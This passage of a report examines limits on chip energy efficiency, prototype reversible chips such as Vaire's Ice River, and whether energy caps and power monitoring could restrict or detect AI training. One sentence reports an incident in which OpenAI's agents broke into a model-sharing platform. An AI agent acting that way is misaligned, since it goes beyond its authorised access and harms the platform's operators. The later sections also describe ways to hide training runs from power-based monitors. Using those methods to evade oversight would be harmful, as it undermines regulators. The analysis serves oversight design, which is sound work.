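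### How efficient could conventional chips become?

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2023 that conventional chips could eventually reach about 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit FLOP per joule. They define conventional chips as digital chips that store bits as electric charge, keep memory separate from logic and turn their signal energy into heat at every switch. The estimate excludes adiabatic designs, analogue chips, optical links and carbon nanotubes. They chose 4-bit arithmetic because it needs the least energy of the formats that seem useful for AI, so the limit is optimistic.

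Their model adds up the energy for switching transistors and charging wires. For each input, they use a range of values they consider possible for a highly optimised chip.

| Input | Today | Range at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 10^-17 to 10^-16 J | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J |
| Switches per 4-bit FLOP | Not estimated | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10^-10 F | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 F |
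| Wire length per switch | About 240 nm | 12.5 to 190 nm |
| Supply voltage | About 0.7 V | 0.1 to 0.6 V |

The energy used for switching is the energy per switch times the number of switches. The energy per switch stays well above kT ln 2 for reliability. The result is between 3.3 × 10^14 and 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP per joule.

The number of switches is the least certain input, mainly because real chips need circuitry beyond the multiplier. A 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800 transistors if multiplier size grows with the square of the precision. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 uses about ten times as many for each 16-bit FLOP.

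The energy for the wires is

E = C × L × N × V²,

where C is the capacitance per metre, L is the length of wire per switch, N is the number of wires charged per FLOP and V is the supply voltage. To find today's wire length, Ho and colleagues worked backwards from the H100's power and got about 240 nanometres per transistor, roughly five times the spacing of the smallest transistors. They assumed that this ratio would hold as transistors shrink.

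Voltage has the largest effect because energy depends on its square, so going from 0.7 to 0.1 volts would cut energy use by a factor of 49. In theory a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts, but its current when on would then be only about four times its current when off, and Ho and colleagues think the errors would cancel the savings. Some other studies they cite put the most efficient voltage at about 0.2 volts, because leakage wastes more energy below that. According to others, practical chips need at least 0.5 volts.

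These inputs give between 2.4 × 10^13 and 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule for the wires. (The paper prints 1.5 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^18, although it also refers to a best case of about 10^19. The difference has little effect on the combined estimate compared with its other uncertainties.)

Leakage turned out to be small enough to ignore with newer transistors. One older type leaks about 10 billionths of an ampere per transistor, so 80 billion of them would waste 520 watts, most of the H100's power. The same number of FinFETs, newer transistors in which the gate wraps around a raised fin of silicon, might waste only about 0.01 watts. That would add just 5% to the roughly 0.2 watts used by a chip doing 10^15 FLOP per second at the estimated limit. Ho and colleagues warn that leakage could matter more at very low voltages, which also produce the most optimistic results.

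To combine the two parts, they repeatedly drew a random value from each range and added up the energies. The 4.7 × 10^15 is the geometric mean of the results. The standard deviation is about 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, so a plausible range runs from about 9 × 10^14 to 2.4 × 10^16. These results depend on the input ranges they chose, and another engineer could reasonably choose different ones.

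At 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, each 4-bit FLOP would still use 74,000 times kT ln 2, the Landauer bound for a single bit. Conventional chips would therefore stop improving long before they came close to that bound.

The estimate is probably too high for real programs, because it covers only the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits and leaves out reading from memory. At 3.44 picojoules per bit, fetching one 4-bit number from HBM3e takes as much energy as about 65,000 FLOP at the limit. Unless memory also becomes far more energy-efficient, a chip could approach 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule only on tasks that reuse each number tens of thousands of times.

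### How much of the headroom remains

The H100 cannot do 4-bit arithmetic, so Ho and colleagues converted their limit to 16 bits. They assumed that energy grows with the square of the precision, so a 16-bit FLOP would use 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The converted limit is 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule at 16 bits, about 207 times what the H100 achieves.

By the same method, Rubin has a factor of 130 to 170 left. But Rubin has a 4-bit mode, so it can also be compared directly with the original limit, which leaves a factor of 240 to 310. This is more than the H100 seemed to have three years earlier, because Rubin's 4-bit rate is less than nine times its 16-bit rate, not 16 times, so real chips gain less from lower precision than the conversion assumed. One likely cause is data movement, since the energy for moving a number depends on its length, not the square of its length.

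Either way, most of the room for improvement remains. Moving the estimated limit by one standard deviation in either direction changes the factor in the direct comparison to about 50 or 1,500, so the uncertainty in the estimate is far larger than NVIDIA's gains since 2023. If chips improved by 40% a year, they would take 16 or 17 years to close a 240- to 310-fold gap.

### Distance from the speed bound

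The gap between a chip and the Margolus–Levitin bound is far larger. An H100 at full power draws 700 joules in one second. A system that held 700 joules throughout that second could switch between distinct states at most 4.2 × 10^36 times. The H100 completes about 10^15 FLOP in that time, so it falls short by a factor of about 4 × 10^21.

Much of this gap arises because the comparison uses the 700 joules the chip draws in one second, while the bound depends on the energy present at one time. The chip never holds that much signal energy at once. The choice of one second is also arbitrary. In a millisecond the chip draws only 0.7 joules, so the same method gives a maximum rate a thousand times lower, although the chip runs the same way.

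A fairer comparison might use the energy the chip draws in one tick, about 4 × 10^-7 joules, as a rough measure of the energy in its signals. It should also count transistor switches instead of FLOP, because one FLOP involves many changes of state. If a tenth of its transistors switch at each tick, the H100 makes about 1.5 × 10^19 switches per second, and the gap falls to a factor of about 160 million. Including the mass-energy of a kilogram of hardware would instead add 14 orders of magnitude to the original figure.

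Reilly and Lloyd explain the gap by saying that each logic gate moves millions of electrons. That seems too high for a transistor alone, because the capacitance they give, 0.1 femtofarads (10^-16 farads), holds only about 600 electrons at one volt. Charging a millimetre of wire does take about a million electrons.

The speed bound allows a signal of 10^-17 joules to flip in 1.7 × 10^-17 seconds. An H100 clock cycle is about 30 million times longer. Chips run far below the bound because their wires take time to charge and because faster switching produces more heat than the cooling can remove. Recovering nearly all of the signal energy would greatly reduce a chip's electricity use but would not bring it closer to the bound.

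## Prototype chips that recover energy

A chip that recovers its signal energy needs logic that preserves information and a power supply that can take energy back. University groups had the logic working by the 1990s. The power supply took much longer to develop and remains a weak point.

### Processors of the 1990s

In 1978 Fredkin and Toffoli sketched a circuit that passed energy between coils and capacitors. It needed about one coil per gate, and they did not specify how to control its switches. Frank's *Reversible Computing* (2021) traces the designs that followed. In 1992 Koller and Athas conjectured that reversible circuits could not carry results from one step to the next, but a year later Younis and Knight designed a reversible circuit that did so.

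A fully adiabatic circuit must match the voltages on either side of a transistor before turning it on. It must also wait until little current is flowing before turning the transistor off, because the transistor's resistance rises as it turns off.

Between 1996 and 1999 Michael Frank, Thomas Knight, Norman Margolus and three colleagues built Tick, FlatTop and Pendulum, which Frank calls the first reversible processor chips. The builders showed that the chips' logic worked, but not that it saved electricity. According to Fanatical Futurist's *Reversible computing breakthroughs could reduce AI energy consumption x4000 fold* (2025), the MIT demonstration circuits recovered power that the external supply then lost, so the power drawn from the wall did not necessarily fall.

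Suppose a power supply makes a slow voltage ramp by passing current from a fixed voltage V through a regulating transistor. Charging a wire of capacitance C to V then takes CV² of energy from the supply, as in an ordinary chip, however slow the ramp is, because the slow ramp only moves the heat from the logic to the regulator.

A resonator avoids this because its voltage rises and falls naturally. But a simple resonator produces a sine wave, and the logic needs flat stretches during which transistors can switch safely. Frank's group at Sandia National Laboratories designed a supply that adds sine waves at 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 times a base frequency to produce a waveform with nearly flat tops and straight ramps. In *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, Frank and Edwards (2023) report that the supply had a quality factor Q of about 3,000 in simulations with a simple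 load.

The logic itself looks very efficient in simulation. In a 180-nanometre process, Frank's shift registers (chains of cells that pass bits along) dissipated 6.9 × 10^-18 joules per transistor per cycle at 1 MHz. That is close to the H100's average of 4.8 × 10^-18 joules, even though the H100 uses a far newer process. However, the H100's clock is about 1,800 times faster.

### What Ice River measured

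Hannah Earley, who derived the scaling law for large reversible machines, co-founded the London company Vaire Computing in 2021. Frank joined in 2024. The company's first test chip, Ice River, combines reversible logic with a resonator on the same piece of silicon. Frank told Science News that no earlier chip had done this (*This experimental computer chip reuses energy*).

A foundry made Ice River in a 22-nanometre process. The chip contains shift registers and adders, which Earley described as deliberately simple and unoptimised in Clarke's *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy*. Data moves through the chip at 500 MHz. The tests took place in August 2025, and Vaire presented results on 9 September, according to AI Infra Summit's *Introduction to Near-Zero Energy Computing* (2025).

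The results are Vaire's own. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy recovery factor of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder. Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines the factor as

R = logic energy / energy dissipated per cycle,

so the share of energy recovered is 1 − 1/R. An ordinary chip has a factor of 1 and recovers nothing.

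| Recovery factor | Share recovered | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1.41 | 29% | Ice River's adder |
| 1.77 | 44% | Ice River's capacitor array |
| 2 | 50% | Vaire's simulation before the tests |
| About 3,300 | 99.97% | Vaire's expectation for a future resonator |

The adder's 29% matches the saving of around 30% that Science News reports. The adder still turned the other 71% of its signal energy into heat. The array reclaimed 44% of the energy a conventional circuit would dissipate. Quantum Zeitgeist writes that the array can reclaim 1.77 times that energy, but this would make it a source of free energy.

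Science News compares Ice River with a regular chip performing the same computation, but Quantum Zeitgeist compares the resonator with a standard square-wave driver, which suggests that Vaire drove similar test structures in two ways. The choice of baseline matters because a reversible adder usually needs more circuitry than an ordinary one. If it had 50% more capacitance, it would use about 6% more energy than an ordinary adder, even with a recovery factor of 1.41.

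The square-wave baseline seems more likely, since it fits the definition of the factor. Earley also said that the second chip would be designed for competitive performance, power and area, and "not just energy recovery". The first chip therefore shows that an on-chip resonator can recover part of a circuit's signal energy, but it probably doesn't show that reversible adders already beat the best conventional ones.

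Even on the favourable reading, a 1.41-fold increase in operations per joule is about what leading AI chips gain in one year on Epoch AI's trend. Ice River's manufacturing process is also roughly a decade older than the H100's, and Frank and Edwards estimate that the energy of a logic gate has fallen about eightfold per decade.

### Where the 4,000-fold figure comes from

Vaire's stated goal is an AI processor nearly 4,000 times as efficient as a conventional one (Clarke, in *Vaire co-founders discuss adiabatic reversible computing*). Earley says this could take 10 to 15 years (quoted in Boing Boing, *Breakthrough in reversible computing technology promises to solve the computing industry's energy*, 2025).

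The number comes from a theoretical analysis. A Hacker News commenter, colanderman, doubted it, saying that adiabatic circuits typically save only about a factor of ten. Frank, posting as mikepfrank, replied that the saving could be much larger at lower speeds. He said the figure included some benefits from scaling and came from a talk he and Edwards had prepared in 2023.

Frank and Edwards modelled transistors from the industry's roadmap for 2022 to 2037. For each generation, they looked for the voltage, density and clock rate that gave the most switching within a power limit. At 0.01 watts per chip, the gains were:

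- Conventional logic at a reduced voltage of about 0.245 volts would use about 6 times less energy than conventional logic at the end of the roadmap.
- Adiabatic logic at that voltage would use about 405 times less again.

Multiplying the two gives the talk's headline figure of about 2,400. The roadmap projects roughly another factor of two between 2022 and 2037, which would bring the total gain over 2022 chips to nearly 5,000. The 4,000 figure probably comes from a similar combination. If so, a factor of about ten comes from smaller transistors and lower voltages, which conventional chips can also use, and energy recovery contributes a factor of about 400.

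These gains require very low power. An H100 draws as much power as 70,000 chips running at 0.01 watts each. At standard voltages, adiabatic logic built with 2022 transistors reached its peak advantage of 21-fold at 0.18 watts per square centimetre, while an H100 gives off more than 80. The analysis assumed that thermal noise would not yet interfere at the lower voltage, and Frank and Edwards called their results preliminary.

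Frank's larger simulated savings, of ten thousand times or more, assume that the supply delivers ideal waveforms. Losses in a real resonator limit the recovery factor to about Q/π, where Q is the resonator's quality factor. A Q of 3,000 would limit it to about 950, and a recovery factor of 4,000 would need a Q of about 12,600. Ice River's adder and supply together performed like a resonator with a Q of about 4.

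### The second chip and other recent circuits

Vaire planned to raise the data rate to 1 GHz and put more work into the logic in its second chip. In November 2026, the articles listed on Vaire's website included no measurements from that chip. Peddie, in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, described the company's early silicon in 2026 as proof of concept. *Vaire Computing aims to tame the AI energy crisis* (von Hippel, 2025) gives 2027 or 2028 as the target for a commercially competitive chip.

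A different group has built a small neural network from adiabatic circuits. *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* (2025) describes a direct way to measure its energy. A storage capacitor powers the synapses, the parts that multiply inputs by weights. The experimenters had the chip classify an image several times without recharging the capacitor, then measured how far its voltage had dropped. If it fell from V₁ to V₂ over n operations, each operation took

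½C(V₁² − V₂²)/n.

This method counts any energy that fails to return to the capacitor, including energy lost in the supply. However, it covers only the synapses, and the test images were arrows on an 8 by 8 grid of black or white pixels.

Assumptions about how often gates switch can also distort a comparison. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) compares adiabatic and conventional gates assuming that both switch in every cycle. Conventional gates use little energy when their outputs stay the same, and the paper notes that this would reduce the adiabatic advantage. If only a tenth of the conventional gates switch in each cycle, but every adiabatic gate charges and discharges, the adiabatic circuit must use one-tenth as much energy per switch to break even.

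Neural networks suit adiabatic chips partly because their arithmetic circuits can stay busy. They also run well in parallel, so many slow chips can replace a few fast ones (Quanta Magazine, 2025). Halving the clock rate halves the energy per operation and cuts power by a factor of four. Earley told von Hippel that energy falls by a factor of four, but that figure is for power.

Designing such chips is still laborious. Vaire's engineers laid out Ice River partly by hand. Hänninen, Snider and Lent (2014) identified the lack of automated tools as an obstacle, and calculated that adiabatic switching could cut energy use about tenfold in a 32-nanometre process. *RENESIS* (2026) presents a tool that converts an ordinary circuit into a reversible one in any of eight adiabatic styles. The tool compares the energy recovered with the overhead of the extra wires and of undoing intermediate results,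 so it can show when conversion isn't worthwhile.

Better coils could improve the supply. The load on a resonator changes with the data, which disturbs its oscillation, so *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) adds resistors to damp the disturbance. In its results, the logic and resistors together lose about a thirtieth of the energy that enters the circuit, a recovery factor of 30. The design uses superconducting coils, which *Scaling up Reversible Logic with HKI Superconducting Inductors* (2025) had proposed for building larger circuits. If the logic had to sit beside the coils at 4 K, even an ideal refrigerator would multiply its energy use by 75, which would more than cancel the saving unless the cold also allowed a much lower voltage.

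### Superconducting logic

Some circuits use Josephson junctions instead of transistors. A Josephson junction consists of two superconductors separated by a thin barrier, which current below a certain strength can cross without resistance. In an adiabatic quantum flux parametron, a loop with two junctions stores a bit in the direction of its current. An alternating supply current gradually turns a single energy well into two, one for 0 and one for 1, while a weak input current determines which well the loop settles into. The supply then restores the single well and recovers most of the energy.

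In *An adiabatic superconductor 8-bit adder with 24kBT energy dissipation per junction* (2019), Takeuchi and colleagues measured a dissipation of 24 kT, or 1.4 × 10^-21 joules, per junction per cycle at 4.2 K and 5 GHz. This is half the Landauer bound at room temperature, but about 35 times the bound at 4.2 K.

| What the figure includes | Energy per junction per cycle |
|---|---|
| Junction alone | 1.4 × 10^-21 J |
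| With an ideal refrigerator | 1.0 × 10^-19 J |
| With a cooling overhead of 1,000 | 1.4 × 10^-18 J |

Sandia National Laboratories (2022) uses the overhead of 1,000 as a conservative allowance for large cooling plants. With that overhead, a junction uses slightly less than a third of the energy an H100 uses per transistor per tick. The comparison is rough because junctions and transistors do different amounts of work.

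Researchers at Yokohama National University have also made fully reversible versions of these circuits and confirmed that they compute correctly. The Sandia slides cite simulations in which energy multiplied by delay is more than 1,000 times lower than for the best conventional chips on the roadmap. The energy used for cooling would offset most of that advantage.

The largest demonstrations remain small. *MANA* (Ayala and colleagues, 2021) describes a 4-bit processor with more than 20,000 junctions, while an H100 has about four million times as many transistors. The team ran the processor at 100 kHz and a separate chip with its arithmetic units at up to 2.5 GHz. A superconducting computer would also need a large, cold memory. The vortex bit that Fridman and colleagues tested might eventually help, but Amir (2026) notes in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* that refrigeration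 considerably shrinks the bit's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips.

### Multiplying with light

Optical processors can avoid the digital steps of multiplication instead of making them reversible. Hamerly and colleagues proposed one such design in *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks Based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (2019). It represents an input a and a weight b by the strengths of two light waves. A half-silvered mirror combines the waves into two beams, and detectors measure their power. The difference between the two readings is

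½(a + b)² − ½(a − b)² = 2ab.

The detector can add up many such products as electric charge before the total is read out. No circuit has to store and erase the intermediate bits that a digital multiplier would produce, although the detector absorbs the light.

The minimum energy for multiplying with light depends on noise, because light arrives as separate photons whose number varies randomly. In simulations of image recognition, Hamerly and colleagues found that as little as 5 × 10^-20 joules of light per multiplication and addition could be enough. That is 17 times kT ln 2, the Landauer bound for erasing one bit, so it is below the bound only for a digital circuit that erases more than 17 bits per multiplication. For comparison, even the 4-bit multiplier of Ho and colleagues performs about 30 switching operations.

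Wang and colleagues tested the principle in *An optical neural network using less than 1 photon per multiplication* (2022). Their system recognised handwritten digits with about 90% accuracy using 0.66 detected photons per multiplication, or 2.5 × 10^-19 joules. With 3.1 photons it reached 99%. Less than one photon per multiplication can be enough because only the sum has to be accurate. A thousand products at 0.66 photons each give about 660 photons, and random variation changes that total by about 4%.

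These figures count the light alone. A working system also has to turn stored numbers into light and turn the detector signals back into numbers. Suppose that an N by N matrix of weights multiplies B inputs at once and that each conversion takes an energy c. There are N² weights, NB input numbers and NB output numbers to convert, and N²B multiplications to share the cost, so the conversion energy per multiplication is

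c(2/N + 1/B).

Fast converters use roughly 10^-12 joules per number. With N and B both equal to 1,000, conversion takes 3 × 10^-15 joules per multiplication. That is about 12,000 times the light energy that Wang and colleagues measured, but about 230 times less than an H100 uses for an 8-bit multiplication and addition at its peak rate. With a single input, the conversion energy per multiplication rises to 10^-12 joules, slightly more than the H100 uses at its peak rate. An optical processor can avoid converting the weights again by holding them in place, but a large model has far more weights than one matrix can hold.

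### What a large AI model would need

None of these prototypes comes close to the scale needed to run a model with a trillion 8-bit weights. Such a model needs eight trillion bits of memory, and the hardware has to move those bits to the circuits that do the arithmetic.

| Missing piece | Adiabatic silicon | Superconducting logic | Optical multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Extra circuitry, plus more chips to make up for slow clocks | Far denser circuits | Smaller light modulators and detectors |
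| Speed | Large savings at useful clock rates | A whole processor at gigahertz rates | Converters that keep up with the light |
| Memory | An efficient link to ordinary memory | Large memory that works in the cold | Electronic storage for weights and results |
| Design tools | Automated design of complete processors | Tools for circuits with billions of parts | Software that allows for noise and limited precision |
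| Data movement | Low-energy transfers on and off the chip | Links between the cold circuits and the room | Cheaper conversion between electronics and light |

Earley told Clarke that converting everything to reversible logic brings diminishing returns, so Vaire plans to build hybrid chips, converting the parts that use the most energy first.

Memory would limit the energy savings from such a chip. Reading a 16-bit weight from HBM3e takes about 5.5 × 10^-11 joules, and the H100's arithmetic circuits use about 3 × 10^-13 joules to multiply by it and add the result. If a model uses each weight for only one token per read, eliminating the arithmetic energy would save less than 1% of the total. If it uses each weight for a thousand tokens per read, eliminating the arithmetic energy would reduce the total about 6.5-fold. A 4,000-fold gain for the whole system would require memory and data movement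 to improve by a similar factor, or the model to use each read for hundreds of times as many tokens.

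## What an energy cap on an AI system guarantees

Suppose a regulator allows an AI developer one gigawatt-hour (GWh) of electricity, or 3.6 × 10^12 joules. A 100-megawatt data centre uses that much in ten hours. The world's AI data centres, which had a combined capacity of about 30 gigawatts in late 2025 according to Epoch AI, would use that much in two minutes at full power. How much computing the developer gets from one GWh depends on the hardware.

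### One gigawatt-hour in operations

| Hardware | Unit | Most that 1 GWh allows |
|---|---|---|
| H100s in a data centre, with overheads and failures | 16-bit FLOP | 8 × 10^23 |
| H100 at its peak rate | 16-bit FLOP | 5 × 10^24 |
| Rubin at its peak rate | 16-bit FLOP | 6 to 8 × 10^24 |
| Rubin at its peak rate | 4-bit FLOP | 5 to 7 × 10^25 |
| Estimated limit of conventional chips | 16-bit FLOP | 1.1 × 10^27 |
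| Estimated limit of conventional chips | 4-bit FLOP | 1.7 × 10^28 |
| Any machine that erases random bits at 300 K | Bit erasures | 1.25 × 10^33 |
| Reversible machine | Reversible steps | No ceiling from dissipation |

Ho and colleagues estimate the limit with an uncertainty of about a factor of five in each direction, which gives a range of 3 × 10^27 to 9 × 10^28 for the 4-bit figure.

The table uses several units, so dividing one row by another can mislead. For example, if a 4-bit FLOP takes 30 to 3,000 switches, a chip whose switches dissipated only the Landauer minimum could do between 4 × 10^29 and 4 × 10^31 FLOP with one GWh, not 1.25 × 10^33.

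By Reilly and Lloyd's formula, a reversible machine that makes one error in 10^15 steps could take at most 2.5 × 10^46 steps per GWh, because it still has to erase its errors.

By the same arithmetic, a cap that holds for every machine that erases bits would have to be very small. If a regulator wants to rule out more than 10^26 FLOP and assumes that each FLOP erases at least 30 bits, the Landauer bound puts the cap at 8.6 million joules, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours. One H100 uses that much energy in under three and a half hours. Jafari and colleagues base their "provable guarantees" against runaway AI on the Landauer bound, so a power cap that delivered such a guarantee would have to be about this strict. It still would not cover reversible machines. Any cap that allows useful computing has to rely on an estimate of how efficient the hardware is.

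### Adding slower chips

With ordinary chips, a power cap limits the rate of computation fairly directly. Once an operator has enough chips to use all the permitted power, buying more adds little speed. Running more chips at a lower voltage and speed saves some energy per operation, but only down to the voltage at which leakage and errors outweigh the savings.

Adiabatic chips gain much more from running slowly. Leave leakage aside for now, and suppose that each of M chips performs f operations per second at an energy of af per operation:

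1. Each chip uses af × f = af² watts, so all of them together use Maf².
2. Under a power cap P, they can run at f = √(P/(Ma)).
3. Their total rate is Mf = √(PM/a).

Four times as many reversible chips, each running at half the speed, do twice as much computing on the same power. Twice as many chips at half the speed do the same amount of computing on half the power, which is how von Hippel describes the appeal of reversible chips for AI.

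Leakage eventually stops the gain. If each chip also leaks b watts, the total power is M(af² + b), and the total rate becomes

√((PM − bM²)/a).

The total rate of operations is highest when M = P/2b. Leakage then uses half the power, and the rate is P/(2√(ab)), which is the cap divided by the chips' lowest achievable energy per operation. Adding more chips beyond this number reduces the total rate. The table below applies the formula to the one-millimetre wire with a nanowatt of leakage, under a cap of one watt.

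| Circuits sharing one watt | Operations per second, each | Operations per second, total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 54 million | 2.7 × 10^14 |
| 50 million | 17 million | 8.4 × 10^14 |
| 500 million | 3.8 million | 1.9 × 10^15 |
| 900 million | 1.3 million | 1.2 × 10^15 |
| 1 billion | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary circuits driving the same wires would manage about 1.2 × 10^13 operations per second on one watt, however many of them shared it.

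A cap on total energy is looser than a power cap, because the operator can also take more time. With an energy budget E and a running time t, and again ignoring leakage, M adiabatic chips can perform √(EMt/a) operations. Running for four times as long doubles the number of operations, but a slow run can be overtaken by a later one that uses better chips and methods. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) applies a formula for the longest training run worth starting and gets about four and a half months at today's rates of progress. Under a treaty that slowed progress, the longest run worth starting would be about two years.

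Chip prices also discourage operators from running many slow chips. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and its electricity for five years at about $3,000. If an adiabatic chip cost the same and used as much power at full speed, running twice as many chips at half the speed would save $1,500 of electricity for every extra $30,000 chip. This would not be worth doing to cut the power bill, but a developer under a strict energy cap might do it because the alternative is doing less computing.

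### What a 1.41-fold or a 4,000-fold saving would change

Ice River's adder had an energy recovery factor of 1.41. If energy per operation fell by the same factor across an entire H100 data centre, the maximum computation possible with one GWh would rise from 5 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^24 FLOP. A regulator could offset this increase by lowering the energy cap by 29%.

The real effect would probably be smaller, because processors use only about 40% of the power in AI data centres. If processors alone improved, while cooling and everything else used as much energy as before, total energy use would fall by 12% and the same energy budget would allow 13% more computing.

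On the same assumption, making the processors 4,000 times as efficient would raise total computation by only two-thirds, because the other equipment would still use 60% of the original energy. A much larger gain would require memory, networking and cooling to improve too. One GWh would then allow 2 × 10^28 16-bit FLOP, nearly twenty times the estimated limit for conventional chips. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 5 megawatt-hours, roughly what an average American household uses in six months.

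A developer who got most of that gain by running chips slowly would need many more chips. When energy per operation is proportional to speed, a 400-fold energy saving at the same total rate takes 400 times as many chips. A regulator would notice this by counting chips, but not by monitoring electricity use alone.

### Caps on electricity, heat, stored energy and chips

An energy cap could limit the electricity a facility draws, the heat it gives off or the energy it holds. A regulator could also cap the number of chips. These caps differ most when the AI system or the people running it can obtain hardware that the regulator did not plan for.

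| Cap on | With known hardware | With unknown, better hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity drawn | Limits operations to energy × known efficiency | Limits bit erasures, but not reversible steps |
| Heat released | Same, and also covers batteries and on-site generation | Same as for electricity |
| Energy stored | No practical limit | Limits changes between distinct states, but not logic gates |
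| Number of chips | Limits operations to chips × peak rate × time | No limit, unless the cap counts performance |

Electricity is the easiest of these to meter, but the meter misses energy from gas burned on site or batteries charged before monitoring began. Heat is harder to measure accurately, but it includes energy from every source. The equipment needed to remove it can also reveal a large facility. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that 10,000 H100s need cooling towers or large chiller plants, which look out of place on such a small building. A facility with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

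A cap on stored energy would be useless in practice. Aguirre's proposed limit of 10^20 FLOP per second equals 3 × 10^23 switches per second if each FLOP takes 3,000 switches. By the Margolus–Levitin bound, a machine needs only 5 × 10^-11 joules to change state at that rate. An H100 draws about 8,000 times as much energy in a single clock tick, so a cap strict enough to enforce Aguirre's limit through this bound would ban every existing computer. Even that cap would not stop every conceivable computer from exceeding the limit, because Jordan showed that a machine can perform many gates while passing through only a few distinct states.

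A cap on the number of chips counters the strategy of adding slow chips, because a slow chip counts as much as a fast one. But such a cap goes out of date quickly. A Rubin chip does about four times as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, but only 1.2 to 1.6 times as many per joule. For 16-bit work, replacing H100s with Rubins would therefore have loosened a cap on the number of chips more than a cap on energy.

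The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute counts chips in H100-equivalents. A cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents must be registered, with further limits on memory and network speed. The treaty defines the unit by 16-bit performance, so four Rubin chips count as about 16 H100s. But at 4 bits, those four chips do about four times as many operations per second as 16 H100s do at 8 bits, the lowest precision H100s support.

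### Thresholds in laws and treaty proposals

Laws on AI set thresholds in operations rather than energy. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. H100 chips running at their peak rate would use 2 GWh for 10^25 FLOP and 20 GWh for 10^26. Data-centre overheads and failures raise these figures to about 13 and 126 GWh. At the estimated efficiency limit of conventional chips, 10^25 16-bit FLOP would take 9.4 MWh, slightly less than an American household uses in a year.

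Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for verifying or restricting AI development internationally. Four of them cap the total computation used for training, at values from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and two of those also cap the rate, at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP per second. None of the thresholds is in joules or watts. Five of the eight proposals would monitor power consumption, but to find hidden facilities.

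The number of operations is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In response, Kaplan (2026) published the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan considers pretraining loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, including that it does not cover reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code.

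Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capability. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said a threshold of 10^26 on its own could miss capable models and had failed to cover the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and it has recommended 10^25 since June 2026.

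backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, calls the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, since dangerous training may soon fit in clusters that nobody monitors. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models leaves room for Anthropic's largest ones to have used more than 10^26. That is a fair reading, but it does not help the regulator much, because the smaller models were also good enough to advance the frontier.

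### Using power to detect training

Proposals from 2025 gave electricity a secondary role. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues suggest finding undeclared clusters through inspections, suppliers' records and satellite or infrared images. They expect well-hidden sites, and training spread over many small ones, to be hard to detect with these methods. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart point out that switched-off chips draw no power and so cannot be used to break an agreement. Checking this with a power meter requires no conversion rate from energy to computation, but keeping the chips off also prevents all the useful work they could do.

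Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, detect training from the pattern of power use instead of the total. When many chips train a model together, they alternate about once a second between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. A meter on the facility's supply can detect this rhythm if it takes at least two readings a second, and a program can follow it as it drifts.

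On simulated data, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only large variations in the work per cycle had much success. The most effective version hid training in 73% of five-minute windows, but over a full day the method still caught 87% of such runs. In a small test, training hidden this way needed 93% more computing to reach the same result.

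A battery between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm that the method detects, though a second meter on the battery would reveal it. Other regular workloads can set off false alarms, and nobody has yet tested the method on a real facility. The method also doesn't measure how much computing takes place. Kimpson and colleagues note that total energy bounds the amount of computation "only weakly" when the operator is trying to deceive the inspector.

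Parshall asks whether an electricity grid could reveal small, undeclared training sites. Sixteen H100s draw about 16 kilowatts including the rest of their servers, and cooling brings the total to about 26 kilowatts, more than 20 times the average for an American household. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that power monitoring can find small sites, since even a 100-kilowatt load blends in with millions of ordinary businesses. Parshall answers that most businesses use much less power at night, while a training site runs around the clock. In one measured sample, fewer than 1% of buildings averaging more than 50 kilowatts had a similarly flat profile. Parshall has the better argument for a site with its own meter, provided inspectors can trust the utility's data, which a government hiding its own site could falsify.

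A site hidden behind the meter of a large factory or hospital is another matter. About 235,000 American sites are large enough to hide 16 H100s, so inspectors would have to visit some at random. If an operator has n hidden sites and inspectors visit a share s of the possible hosts, the chance of missing every hidden site is

(1 − s)^n.

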